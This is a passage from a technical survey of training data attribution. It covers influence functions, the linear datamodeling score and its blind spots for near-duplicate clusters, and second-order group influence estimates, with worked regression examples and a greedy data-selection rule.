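No theory predicted such high correlations. The penalties in these experiments were so weak that the bounds on copies allowed a wide scatter, yet the results lay close to a single curve.

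Koh and colleagues also showed that the ranking can fail completely. Removing a group reduces the curvature more in some directions than in others, so it can rotate the shift in the parameters as well as lengthen it. If the predicted shift and the Newton estimate point in different directions, the two can give any pair of values for some test input, including values with opposite signs. They generated 120 points in 60 dimensions, picked the 120 pairs of points whose removal gave the largest angle between the two shifts, and solved for a test input that made the correlation disappear. Some estimates then had the wrong sign. They chose both the pairs and the test input adversarially, and having only two examples per parameter gives each example a lot of leverage. The counterexample therefore shows that the high correlations depend on properties of the data, but not how often real data lack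 those properties.

### Neural networks and redundant sources

The 2019 experiments left open whether the correlation holds for neural networks. Hu and colleagues tested the hardest case, finding the set whose removal changes a prediction the most. On a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, recomputing the scores after each removal found more influential sets than taking the examples with the highest scores, at every set size they tried. They had already shown for linear regression that scores can correlate well with true effects overall but be wrong about the most extreme examples.

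In a neural network, errors in the individual scores are hard to separate from errors from adding them up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting predictors directly to the results of retraining on many subsets. The linear predictor gives each block of training data a fixed contribution, so it is additive, but it doesn't use derivatives. The other predictors allow interactions.

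In one task designed to contain strong interactions, a small transformer had to chain arithmetic relations. Several of the 24 blocks of data were redundant because they taught the same relation. With 1,024 retrained models for fitting, the linear predictor had a normalized squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, compared with 0.071 for the best interaction model.

The gap was much smaller on a more ordinary task. For Qwen2-7B, a language model, fine-tuned on examples about sport and music, the linear predictor explained 58% of the variance between subsets and a single interaction model explained 67%. A predictor with a separate term for every pair explained 57%, so allowing interactions helped only when the form of the model suited the data. These results suggest that additive scores can be adequate for ordinary fine-tuning data but very poor for data with interchangeable sources.

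### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work evaluates attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), a paper on a scalable attribution method of the same name. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes another method, sets out the usual procedure. The evaluator draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, and trains a model on each. For a given test example, the method under evaluation supplies a score $\tau_i$ for every training example. The LDS is then

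$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation and $\hat\theta_{S_j}$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$. As Zhu and Cangelosi describe, the evaluator then averages this over test examples.

The formula assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, and random subsets rarely reveal the cases where they don't. Suppose each of a dataset's 50,000 examples has exactly one near-duplicate in the dataset. A random group of 100 examples contains 0.1 near-duplicate pairs on average, while a group of 100 chosen for similarity can contain 50.

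The subsets in an LDS test are much larger, often half of the data, so they do contain many such pairs. But a random half almost never contains all or none of a large cluster. If a cluster has sixteen copies and each is kept with probability one half, about 98% of subsets keep between four and twelve. The redundancy matters most when no copies are kept, which happens in only one subset in 65,536.

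The two-parameter model shows how lenient this test can be. If each label-1 copy is kept with probability one half and the label-0 examples always stay, the summed first-order scores have an LDS of about 0.98. Yet the same scores rank the two clusters in the wrong order and underestimate the effect of removing the larger cluster by a factor of five. The LDS is high because most of the variation between subsets comes from the two label-1 copies, and the scores predict that part well.

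Hu and colleagues therefore question whether a high LDS means that a method estimates influence better, since its scores may just happen to fit the additive assumption. They call for metrics that measure how an example's influence depends on the other data.

Heidari and colleagues provide evidence that the LDS can also hide improvements. On a task with eight blocks of data, the direct predictions of one interaction model (a kernel regression) had a rank correlation of 0.738 with retraining, compared with 0.341 for the linear predictor. To compute the LDS, they reduced each predictor to one number per block, its Shapley value, which is the block's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the blocks. After this step the kernel model scored only 0.386, so the LDS showed little of its advantage over the linear predictor.

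They also give a case in which the LDS is undefined even though the scores are exact. A model succeeds only if its training data include block 1 or 2, and also block 3 or 4. By symmetry, each block has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of blocks has a summed score of 1/2. Four of the six pairs succeed and two fail, but because the summed score never varies, its correlation with success is undefined.

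The LDS is still worth using because its random subsets don't depend on the method or the test example, so one collection of retrained models can evaluate every method on every test example. A test that removes each method's top-scoring examples needs new training runs for each combination of method and test example. The LDS also makes results comparable across papers because it is widely used. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used metrics. The same paper notes that, although the LDS takes less compute than other retraining tests, it still takes far too much for tuning a method's settings in practice.

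Many uses also need only a rough ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, TRAK's linear approximation of the model introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. That is enough to find a few unusual examples that drive a prediction, but it doesn't help with large clusters of near-duplicates, because each example in them has little influence by itself.

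It is reasonable to report the LDS together with a test of the intended use. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also tests how well the scores detect wrong labels and select training data. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which attributes a model's answer to passages in its prompt, also removes the highest-scoring passages and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Removing a passage requires no retraining, so both tests are practical in that setting. For redundancy in training data, the corresponding test is to remove groups of deliberately similar examples, as Heo and colleagues do.

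### How much an additive score can explain

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, work out exactly what the best possible additive scores leave out. They treat the outcome of training as a function $f(x)$ of which examples are present, where each example is present independently with probability $p$. Any such function can be written as

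$$f(x) = \hat f_\emptyset + \sum_i \hat f_i\,\phi_i + \sum_{i<j}\hat f_{ij}\,\phi_i\phi_j + \cdots,$$

where $\phi_i$ records whether example $i$ is present, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The degree of a term is the number of examples in it. The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant $\hat f_\emptyset$.

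The best additive predictor keeps the constant and degree-one terms. Each example's score is the average effect of adding it to a random subset, and the predictor's mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of degree two and higher. The degree-two coefficient $\hat f_{ij}$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the average interaction between the two examples, so this error measures interactions directly.

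The choice of subsets also matters, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when subsets contain half of the data and 0.0475 when they contain 95% of it. With effect sizes held fixed, the variance from interactions, relative to the variance from single-example effects, is therefore about five times smaller at 95%.

The same decomposition shows what happens to a cluster of interchangeable examples, any one of which teaches the model all that the cluster has to offer. For $p=1/2$:

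| Copies in the cluster | Chance that a subset has none | Variance relative to a unique example | Share that additive scores can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.12 | 16% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.004 | 1% |

With ten copies, additive scores account for almost none of the cluster's effect. But the cluster contributes only 0.4% as much variance as a unique example, so this failure barely lowers a test result averaged over random subsets. Removing all ten copies would still change the model as much as removing the unique example.

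Saunshi and colleagues estimate the remainder without fitting additive scores. They train models on pairs of overlapping subsets and measure how the agreement between the two models falls as the overlap shrinks. If the correlation between the subsets is $r$, a term of degree $d$ contributes in proportion to $r^d$, so higher-degree terms fade faster. Fitting a polynomial in $r$ to the results separates the contributions of each degree. The number of models required depends on the desired accuracy, not the size of the dataset, whereas Ilyas and colleagues trained around a million models to fit their additive scores.

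For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the estimated remainder was below 10% of the average squared output. That average includes the constant, so a low percentage isn't necessarily strong evidence for additivity. If a model is always very confident about a test example, the constant is large and the remainder looks small, even if interactions cause most of the variation between subsets. This may partly explain why the additive fit looked best when the models were confidently right or wrong, and much worse near the decision boundary.

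The target function matters too. Saunshi and colleagues consider a model that classifies a test example correctly only if more than half of a set of related training examples are present. When $p$ is above one half, removing one related example rarely changes the outcome, but removing many does. The group effect can then exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

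In a smoother version, the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve in the number of related examples. The log-odds are then exactly additive, even though the probability is not. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their additive scores to a margin of this kind, which may be one reason the scores worked so well. So summed scores can predict a model's margin accurately and still predict poorly when its answer will change.

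### Removing, adding and reweighting

Influence scores and retraining disagree partly because they measure different changes to the data. In the cluster of sixteen copies with four opposing examples, removing all the copies lowers the parameter by 0.800, and adding sixteen more raises it by only 0.089. The first-order estimate is 0.160 in both directions, which is exact only for a very small reweighting.

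Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch and distinguish it from approximation error, in which a method estimates the intended quantity badly. They used logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images to compare exact removal with extra weight, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This is 1 if two rankings order every pair of examples the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

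$\tau$ was 0.980 for the smallest extra weight, 0.00001, and 0.771 for the largest, 0.1. The overlap between the top 5% of each ranking fell from 94% to 59%. If the training loss is an average over the examples, as is usual, these weights correspond to a fifth of a copy and 2,000 copies. Removing an example and adding a copy or two therefore gave nearly the same ranking in this model, and the rankings differed clearly only for very large additions. Li and colleagues tested single examples, so their results don't show how much the rankings of redundant groups would differ.

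For a small image network, the agreement between removal and reweighting was close to zero ($\tau$ between about −0.05 and 0.06). Removing an example and slightly reweighting it should give similar rankings if the trained parameters respond smoothly to the data, so the result may reflect the network's unstable response more than a difference between the two interventions.

Changing the target altered the rankings substantially, even in the logistic regression. Rankings by effect on the test loss and by effect on the model's raw output for the correct class had a $\tau$ of only 0.408, although both used the same intervention and exact calculations.

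The LDS also tests a particular change to the training data, since it measures the effect of training on random subsets. In a dataset made entirely of interchangeable pairs, where every exact leave-one-out score is zero, the summed scores are the same for every subset, so the LDS is undefined. Additive scores fitted to random halves would give each example half its pair's value, because its partner is missing half the time. Those scores correctly predict the effect of removing a whole pair from the full dataset, but wrongly predict that removing one member would have half that effect.

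## The second-order term and its two parts

As the weight changes shrink towards zero, the second difference that defines an interaction becomes a second derivative, which one can compute from the original model without retraining. Adding it to the first-order sum gives the second-order estimate

$$\Delta_f(S)\;\approx\;\sum_j \delta_j\,\phi_j \;+\; \frac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\,\delta_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

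The terms with $i=j$ correct the scores of single examples, and the terms with $i\neq j$ estimate the interactions between examples. The product $\delta_i\delta_j$ is $+1$ whether both examples are removed or both are added, so the correction for a pair has the same sign in either case, as the actual interaction does.

### Differentiating twice

Write $s_j = \partial\hat\theta/\partial w_j = -H^{-1}g_j$ for the first-order shift in the parameters per unit of weight on example $j$. The first derivative of the target function is $\nabla f^\top s_j$. Both factors depend on the weight of example $i$, so the product rule gives two terms:

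$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla f^\top\,\frac{\partial^2\hat\theta}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}}_{\text{parameter response}} \;+\; \underbrace{s_i^\top\,(\nabla^2 f)\,s_j}_{\text{target curvature}} .$$

The parameter-response term arises because the fitted parameters don't move in a straight line as the weights change. The target-curvature term arises because the slope of $f$ changes as the parameters move, so it would remain even if they moved in a straight line. It combines the two first-order shifts through the Hessian of $f$.

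The second derivative of the parameters still needs a formula. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, get it by differentiating the zero-slope condition a second time. The first differentiation gave $g_j + H s_j = 0$, which holds at every nearby setting of the weights. Now raise $w_i$ slightly. Four things change:

- The parameters move by $s_i$, which changes the gradient of example $j$ by $H_j s_i$, where $H_j=\nabla^2\ell_j(\hat\theta)$ is that example's own Hessian.
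- Example $i$ counts for more in the total loss, which adds $H_i$ to $H$.
- The move also changes $H$ by changing the point at which one evaluates it.
- The shift $s_j$ itself changes, and this change is the unknown.

These changes must sum to zero, so

$$\frac{\partial^2\hat\theta}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = -H^{-1}\Big(H_j s_i + H_i s_j + T[s_i,s_j]\Big).$$

Here $T$ is the array of third derivatives of the total loss, and $T[s_i,s_j]$ is the vector obtained by applying it to the two shifts. The formula uses the same inverse Hessian as first-order influence, so there is no new matrix to invert. $T$ has $p^3$ entries, but it doesn't have to be stored because automatic differentiation can compute the product directly. Giordano and colleagues also use this second derivative to bound the error of the first-order estimate of the parameters. If the derivative stays small all the way from the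 old weights to the new ones, the error is small too.

### What the pieces mean for near-duplicates

The first two terms in the bracket are the data-Hessian piece, because they contain the Hessians of the two examples themselves. If $i$ and $j$ are near-duplicates, extra weight on $i$ moves the model towards fitting both of them. The gradient of $j$ then shrinks, and extra weight on $j$ has less left to do. For linear regression with the prediction $x_t^\top\theta$ as the target, the data-Hessian piece contributes

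$$-\,h_{ij}\;x_t^\top H^{-1}(x_i r_j + x_j r_i),$$

with $h_{ij}$ the cross-leverage and $r$ the residuals. The same expression stands in the numerator of Hu and colleagues' exact formula for removing a pair. For exact copies it equals $-2h\phi$, opposite in sign to the influence $\phi$ of each copy, which is what redundancy means. If two inputs are nearly identical but their residuals are equal and opposite, the two products nearly cancel.

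Some interactions don't appear at second order. The earlier complementary pair has an actual interaction of +0.067, but the second-order formula gives zero, and the effect first appears in the third-order term.

The third-derivative piece, $T[s_i,s_j]$, depends on the whole dataset and is harder to interpret. It measures how extra weight on example $i$ changes the curvature that limits how far extra weight on example $j$ moves the parameters. Squared loss has constant curvature, so the piece is zero. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the predicted probability $p$ is one half. If extra weight on $i$ makes the model more confident, the total curvature falls and extra weight on its near-duplicate $j$ moves the parameters further, which counteracts redundancy. If extra weight on $i$ instead brings the predictions closer to one half,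 the piece adds to redundancy.

The running example shows both cases once logistic loss replaces squared loss. With four label-0 examples and $m$ label-1 copies, all with input 1, the fitted parameter is the log-odds $\ln(m/4)$. Halving the number of copies always lowers it by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

| Change | First-order | With data-Hessian piece | With third derivatives too | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
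| Removing 8 of 16 copies | −0.500 | −0.700 | −0.625 | −0.693 |
| Removing 1 of 2 copies | −0.500 | −0.583 | −0.625 | −0.693 |

The full second-order estimate is the same in both rows, but the third-derivative part has opposite signs. In the first row, dropping that part brings the estimate closer to the truth, but only because the omission happens to offset the missing higher-order terms. In the second row, dropping it makes the estimate worse.

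### Targets that are linear in the parameters

If the target function is linear in the parameters, as a linear model's prediction is, its Hessian is zero and the target-curvature term disappears, so all of the second-order interaction comes from the parameter response. Koh and colleagues split the gap between first-order influence and the Newton estimate in the same way, into one part from the Hessian of the removed data and another from the curvature of $f$. Only the first part remains for a linear prediction. A method that corrects only for the curvature of the target, as Heo and colleagues' estimator does, therefore reduces to the plain sum of scores in this case and misses redundancy completely.

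For exact copies in linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much of the first-order error the second-order term corrects. Let $c$ be the number of copies removed or added, $q = x^\top H^{-1}x$ as before, and $u = cq$. For removal, $u$ is the combined leverage of the removed copies.

| | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate ÷ actual effect | $1-u$ | $1+u$ |
| Second-order estimate ÷ actual effect | $1-u^2$ | $1-u^2$ |

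In the running example, removing the two copies gives $u=1/3$, so the second-order estimate is −0.296, compared with a first-order estimate of −0.222 and an actual change of −0.333. About half of the improvement comes from better scores for the single copies and half from the interaction. The second-order term recovers 0.037 of the interaction's 0.067.

On removal, $u$ is below 1, so the second-order estimate is always closer to the true effect than the first-order one, but it can still be poor when leverage is high. For the sixteen copies, $u$ is 0.8, and the second-order estimate is only 36% of the true effect. On addition, $u$ has no upper limit. Adding four copies to the four original examples gives a second-order estimate of zero, and adding eight gives −2.0 when the actual change is +0.667. The first-order estimate for eight copies, +2.0, is also inaccurate, but it has the right sign.

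### When the target is a test loss

A loss on a held-out example is curved in the parameters, so both terms contribute. In the earlier squared-loss example, let the target be the loss on a test example with input 1 and label 1, $f(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Removing the copies raises this loss.

| Change | First-order | Plus target curvature | Plus both terms | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the two copies | +0.148 | +0.173 | +0.222 | +0.278 |
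| Adding two copies to the four | −0.500 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.278 |

In the first row, the first-order shift in the parameter is −0.222 and the slope of $f$ is −2/3. Their product, 0.148, is the first-order term. The second derivative of $f$ is 1, so the target-curvature term adds half the squared shift, 0.025. The parameter-response term moves the parameter another −0.074, which adds 0.049 to the loss.

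In the second row both corrections again have the right sign, but together they overshoot. The first-order estimate is nearly twice the true effect, and the full second-order estimate is less than half of it. Either correction alone would have been more accurate, with an error of 0.097 for the target-curvature term and 0.028 for the parameter-response term, compared with 0.153 for both together. The two copies carry half as much curvature as all the existing data, which is too large a change for a second-order expansion to be accurate. An experiment with large groups can therefore make an incomplete correction look better than the complete one.

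The signs of the two terms explain why Koh and colleagues generally saw underestimation, but not when a removal lowered the test loss. A convex test loss curves upwards, so its target-curvature term is never negative. The sign of the parameter-response term depends on whether the removal raises or lowers the test loss. For copies, and for groups that behave like them, the signs are as follows.

| Change | First-order effect | Parameter response | Target curvature | Size of first-order estimate |
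|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal raises the loss | + | + | + | Too small |
| Removal lowers the loss | − | − | + | Either |
| Addition lowers the loss | − | + | + | Too large |
| Addition raises the loss | + | − | + | Either |

When removal raises the loss, the parameter response and the curvature both increase the estimate, so leaving them out causes underestimation. When removal lowers the loss, the parameter response makes the drop larger and the curvature makes it smaller. With the test label changed to 0, the two terms for removing both copies are −0.025 and +0.025, which cancel. The second-order estimate is then −0.074, the same as the first-order estimate, while the actual change is −0.056.

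This curvature matters less for rankings. In binary logistic regression, the loss on one test example either always rises or always falls as the model's linear prediction increases. Koh and colleagues note that the rank correlation is therefore the same for the loss as for the prediction. This doesn't hold for the average loss over many test examples, because a group of training examples can help on some and hurt on others.

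They suggest choosing a target with little curvature where possible. Another remedy is to use influence only to estimate the parameter shift and then evaluate $f$ at the shifted parameters, which takes more computation. In the running example, this second remedy gives exactly the first-order estimate plus target curvature, because $f$ is quadratic. It can't recover the parameter response, because the shift it uses is still a sum over examples. In their experiments, it did little to improve the estimated loss on the removed examples, where the Newton estimate was more accurate.

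### Basu, You and Feizi's estimate for groups

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) keep the parameter-response term but drop its third derivatives. They treat the target as linear, so their estimate has no target-curvature term.

The derivations above change only the group's weights. Basu and colleagues also change the other weights in the opposite direction, to keep the total weight of the data fixed. For a group $S$ that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, they multiply the members' weights by $1+\varepsilon$ and all other weights by $1-\varepsilon\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ removes the group. Without a penalty, rescaling all the remaining weights equally doesn't move the minimum, so the retrained model is the same as in the derivations above. But the path to it is different, and so are the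 approximations along that path.

Expanding the parameters in $\varepsilon$ gives $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)-\hat\theta \approx \varepsilon\,\theta^{(1)}+\varepsilon^2\,\theta^{(2)}$. Let $g_S$ and $H_S$ be the sums of the members' gradients and Hessians. In the notation used here,

$$\theta^{(1)} = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}H^{-1}g_S, \qquad \theta^{(2)} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\big(\alpha I - H^{-1}H_S\big)\,\theta^{(1)} .$$

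Their main theorem concerns up-weighting, so it adds the two: $\theta^{(1)}+\theta^{(2)}$. For removal, $\varepsilon=-1$ reverses the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the shift is $-\theta^{(1)}+\theta^{(2)}$. Written out, the estimated effect of removal is

$$\Delta_f(S)\;\approx\;\frac{1-2\alpha}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_S \;+\; \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}H_S H^{-1} g_S .$$

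An earlier formula in the paper also describes removal but has the signs for up-weighting, so an implementation should use this version.

The bracket in $\theta^{(2)}$ compares the group's share of the curvature with its share of the data. In the running example every input is 1, so the two copies have a third of both and $\theta^{(2)}$ is zero. The factor $1/(1-\alpha)=1.5$ turns the first-order estimate of −0.222 into −0.333, which is exact. In real data, near-duplicates usually have a larger share of the curvature in some direction than of the data, and the second-order term corrects for the excess.

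An example is the earlier model with two separate parameters, in which summed scores wrongly rank the two copies above the sixteen.

| Removed | Actual | First-order sum | Second-order, other weights unchanged | Second-order, total weight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two copies | −0.333 | −0.222 | −0.296 | −0.308 |
| The sixteen copies | −0.800 | −0.160 | −0.288 | −0.616 |

The ordinary second-order estimate still narrowly ranks the pair above the sixteen, but the order is right when the total weight is fixed. Much of this correction comes from the rescaling. Even without $\theta^{(2)}$, the estimates would be −0.241 and −0.416.

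Leaving out the target curvature causes a noticeable error when the target is a test loss. In the one-parameter example, with the two copies removed and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ as the target, Basu and colleagues' formula predicts the parameter exactly but predicts a rise in loss of 0.222 instead of 0.278, and the omitted target curvature accounts for the entire difference of 0.056.

### Cost and choosing influential groups

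Basu and colleagues say the second-order term adds one Hessian-vector product per group, the product of $H_S$ with a vector. That is right if $H^{-1}\nabla f$ and the group's first-order shift $H^{-1}g_S$ are both already available. Their appendix describes a slower procedure that uses conjugate gradients for a second solve with the Hessian. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it took 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the first-order estimate. Both are far faster than retraining, but the second-order estimate needs a new computation for each group, whereas first-order scores only need to be added up.

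Finding the most influential group of a given size also becomes harder. With additive scores one takes the examples with the highest scores. With interactions, the best group may leave out some of them. Basu and colleagues therefore set up a quadratic programme. Let $v_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise. For a group of $k$ examples, they maximise

$$(1-2\alpha)\sum_i v_i\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i \;+\; \sum_{i,j}v_i v_j\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}H_i H^{-1}g_j ,$$

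up to a constant factor. Searching over all groups of size $k$ is infeasible, so they replace the limit on the number of non-zero entries with a limit on the sum of their absolute values, and solve this easier problem by projected gradient steps. The quadratic isn't concave in general, so the steps can end at a local optimum.

The double sum above shows that Basu's estimate does break down into pairs, although Heo and colleagues argue that it has no pairwise structure comparable to their own interaction term. However, its entries cannot be read as similarities between two shifts, because each entry depends on one example's Hessian and the other's gradient.

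Basu and colleagues tested the programme with logistic regression on 20,000 synthetic points from four clusters. For groups of 10% to 30% of the data, it found groups with more influence than the highest-scoring examples or random groups, and the advantage over the highest-scoring examples was greatest for large groups. They measured influence with the same second-order estimate that the programme maximises, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that removing the chosen groups would change the retrained model more than removing the others.

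### How well it matched retraining

The main experiments compare the estimates with retraining. Basu and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST and on 10,000 synthetic points with five features. They removed groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data, some chosen at random and others containing only one class, and looked mainly at the loss on a test example that the model had misclassified. They compared the estimated and actual effects using the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation between them is to a straight line.

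On the synthetic data, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the actual effects when 60% of the data was removed, while the first-order estimates were far off. For random groups of MNIST digits, the correlation improved by more than 40% in almost every case once the groups exceeded 36% of the data. It barely improved for small random groups, as one would expect if removing them hardly changes the model. The appendix reports the same pattern for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, with larger gains once more than a third of the data was removed.

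The single-class groups are closer to redundant data than the random groups are. For them, the correlation improved by at least 15% at every size, including small ones. Images of the same digit have more in common than random images, so removing them shifts the model further in particular directions. But these images are not near-duplicates, and the experiment doesn't isolate redundancy from other effects of removing part of a class.

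These gains must come from differences in the groups' Hessians, not from the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$. Basu and colleagues computed each correlation over groups of a single size, so the factor was constant, and multiplying every estimate by a constant doesn't change the correlation. For the same reason, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates have the right magnitude.

The method failed on a neural network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimates were only marginally better. The network's loss isn't convex, so the Hessian needed damping, and retraining after a large removal may take the model to a different minimum that no expansion around the old one can predict.

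Heo and colleagues later tested Basu's correction on harder groups. Each group consisted of a random training example and its nearest neighbours by model output, usually 400 examples in total, and the models ranged from logistic regression to an image network. Across six combinations of dataset and model, adding the correction to the first-order scores gave unstable rank correlations with retraining. They attribute the instability to the fitted parameters, which may not change smoothly with the data weights in a non-convex model, even though a target such as held-out loss is still smooth in the parameters. This is a reason to distrust the estimated parameter response in neural networks, but it doesn't imply that the actual response is small.

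More recent work suggests that the data-Hessian piece can still help in neural networks when the question is more local. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split the group to be removed into two clusters with similar gradients and compute each cluster's first-order shift. They then choose how far to move along each shift by minimising an objective that includes the curvature of the removed examples. With a single cluster, this only rescales the first-order estimate, and for exact copies in linear regression it does so by the exact factor, $1/(1-ch)$. With two clusters, it can also change the estimate's direction.

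Choi and colleagues measured accuracy by $R^2$, which penalises errors in size as well as order. Even the single-cluster version had a higher $R^2$ than summed scores, and a second cluster raised it further. For logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, with 30% of the data removed, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.891 with one cluster to 0.945 with two. For ResNet9, an image network, with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. However, they compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function rather than with retraining. This function is a modified training problem that removes the group while penalising changes to the original model's outputs and parameters. It avoids the jumps between minima that may have undermined the earlier tests, but leaves open how well the estimates would predict a model trained from scratch. The groups were also random, so few would have contained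 many near-duplicates.

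## Interaction scores from the curvature of the target

Heo and colleagues make the opposite choice to Basu and colleagues: they keep the target-curvature term and drop the parameter response. Their estimator still adds up the members' parameter shifts, but it then follows the curve of the target function along the combined shift. Write $s_S=\sum_{j\in S}s_j$ for the combined first-order shift per unit of weight. The estimated effects are

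$$\text{removal:}\quad \Delta_f(S)\approx -\nabla f^\top s_S+\tfrac12\,s_S^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,s_S,$$

$$\text{addition:}\quad \Delta_f(S)\approx +\nabla f^\top s_S+\tfrac12\,s_S^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,s_S .$$

Only the first term changes sign between the two. The published versions contain factors of $1/N$ and $1/N^2$ because they average the training loss over $N$ examples. Once $s_S$ is available, computing the correction requires one product of the target's Hessian with a vector and no new inverse.

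### The score for a pair

Multiplying out the quadratic term gives a score for every pair of examples:

$$\tfrac12\,s_S^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,s_S=\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S}\kappa_{ii}+\sum_{i<j}\kappa_{ij},\qquad \kappa_{ij}=s_i^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,s_j .$$

The self terms $\kappa_{ii}$ correct the scores of single examples, so they add up like first-order scores do. Unlike first-order scores, each cross term $\kappa_{ij}$ estimates the interaction between two examples. Suppose $f$ is a loss and both examples lower it. If $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive, adding both lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the pair is redundant. If it is negative, the pair is complementary.

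For logistic regression the score factorises. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of label 1 for example $i$ and $y_i$ its actual label, 0 or 1. The gradient is $(p_i-y_i)x_i$, which gives

$$\kappa_{ij}=(p_i-y_i)(p_j-y_j)\;x_i^\top M x_j,\qquad M=H^{-1}(\nabla^2 f)H^{-1}.$$

The residual $p-y$ is negative for every example with label 1 and positive for every example with label 0. The product of two residuals is therefore positive if the examples share a label and negative if they don't. The last factor measures how similar the inputs are, giving the most weight to directions that the training data barely constrain and in which the target curves. Similar inputs thus count as redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't. Examples that the model fits very confidently have tiny residuals, so they hardly interact with other examples.

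Two examples can count as "complementary" even when adding both has no first-order effect. For example, if two copies of one input have opposite labels and the model predicts one half there, their shifts are equal and opposite, so they cancel to first order. The score is negative only because each copy alone would have moved the model and incurred a curvature penalty, which the pair avoids. The sign of $\kappa$ is the same near a class boundary, where the inputs differ in the feature that matters and the second example can supply real information.

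The factorisation also applies to neural networks, with the gradient of the network's outputs in place of the input $x$. With more than two classes, each example has one residual per class, so the product of residuals becomes a product of two lists. Heo and colleagues work out a simple case in which the model gives every example's true class the same high probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. In this case, the residual product is positive for two examples of the same class and negative for two of different classes. The negative value is smaller in magnitude by a factor of $C-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so with ten classes complementarity is a ninth as strong as redundancy.

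They also averaged $\kappa$ over pairs of classes in three image datasets. The averages were highest for pairs within one class and lowest for visually similar examples in different classes, as the formula predicts.

### Greedy selection, step by step

The pair scores give a rule for choosing training data. Suppose $f$ is a loss on the target task and the aim is to pick $K$ examples from a pool. The change in the estimate from adding candidate $j$ to an already chosen set $S$ is

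$$m(j\mid S)=\phi_j+s_S^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,s_j+\tfrac12\kappa_{jj}.$$

The first part is the candidate's ordinary influence score, the second is its interaction with everything chosen so far, and the third is its self term. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. For every candidate, compute and store the shift $s_j$, the influence $\phi_j$ and the product $(\nabla^2 f)s_j$.
2. Start with an empty set and a total shift $s_S=0$.
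3. Compute $m(j\mid S)$ for every remaining candidate.
4. Add the candidate with the lowest score to the set, and its shift to $s_S$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has $K$ members.

Step 3 depends on the chosen set only through a single vector, so each candidate requires one inner product per round, no matter how large the set is.

A small regression illustrates the rule. Two parameters each have four training examples with input 1 and label 0, and no example involves both. The fitted parameters are zero, and the Hessian is 4 in each direction. The target is the total squared-error loss on two test examples with label 1, one for each parameter. Candidates $a$ and $b$ are near-duplicates that involve the first parameter and have labels 2 and 1.9. Candidate $c$ involves the second parameter and has label 1.6.

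| Candidate | Shift | First-order score | $m$ in round 1 | $m$ in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0.500, 0) | −0.500 | −0.375 | chosen |
| $b$ | (0.475, 0) | −0.475 | −0.362 | −0.125 |
| $c$ | (0, 0.400) | −0.400 | −0.320 | −0.320 |

Top-k selection, which here chooses the two best first-order scores, takes $a$ and $b$. The greedy rule also takes $a$ first. The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is $0.5\times0.475=0.2375$, which cancels most of what $b$ would have contributed, so the greedy rule takes $c$ second. Retraining shows that the greedy choice is better: the pair $a$ and $b$ lowers the target by 0.439, while the pair $a$ and $c$ lowers it by 0.589. The first-order sums had predicted 0.975 and 0.900, respectively.

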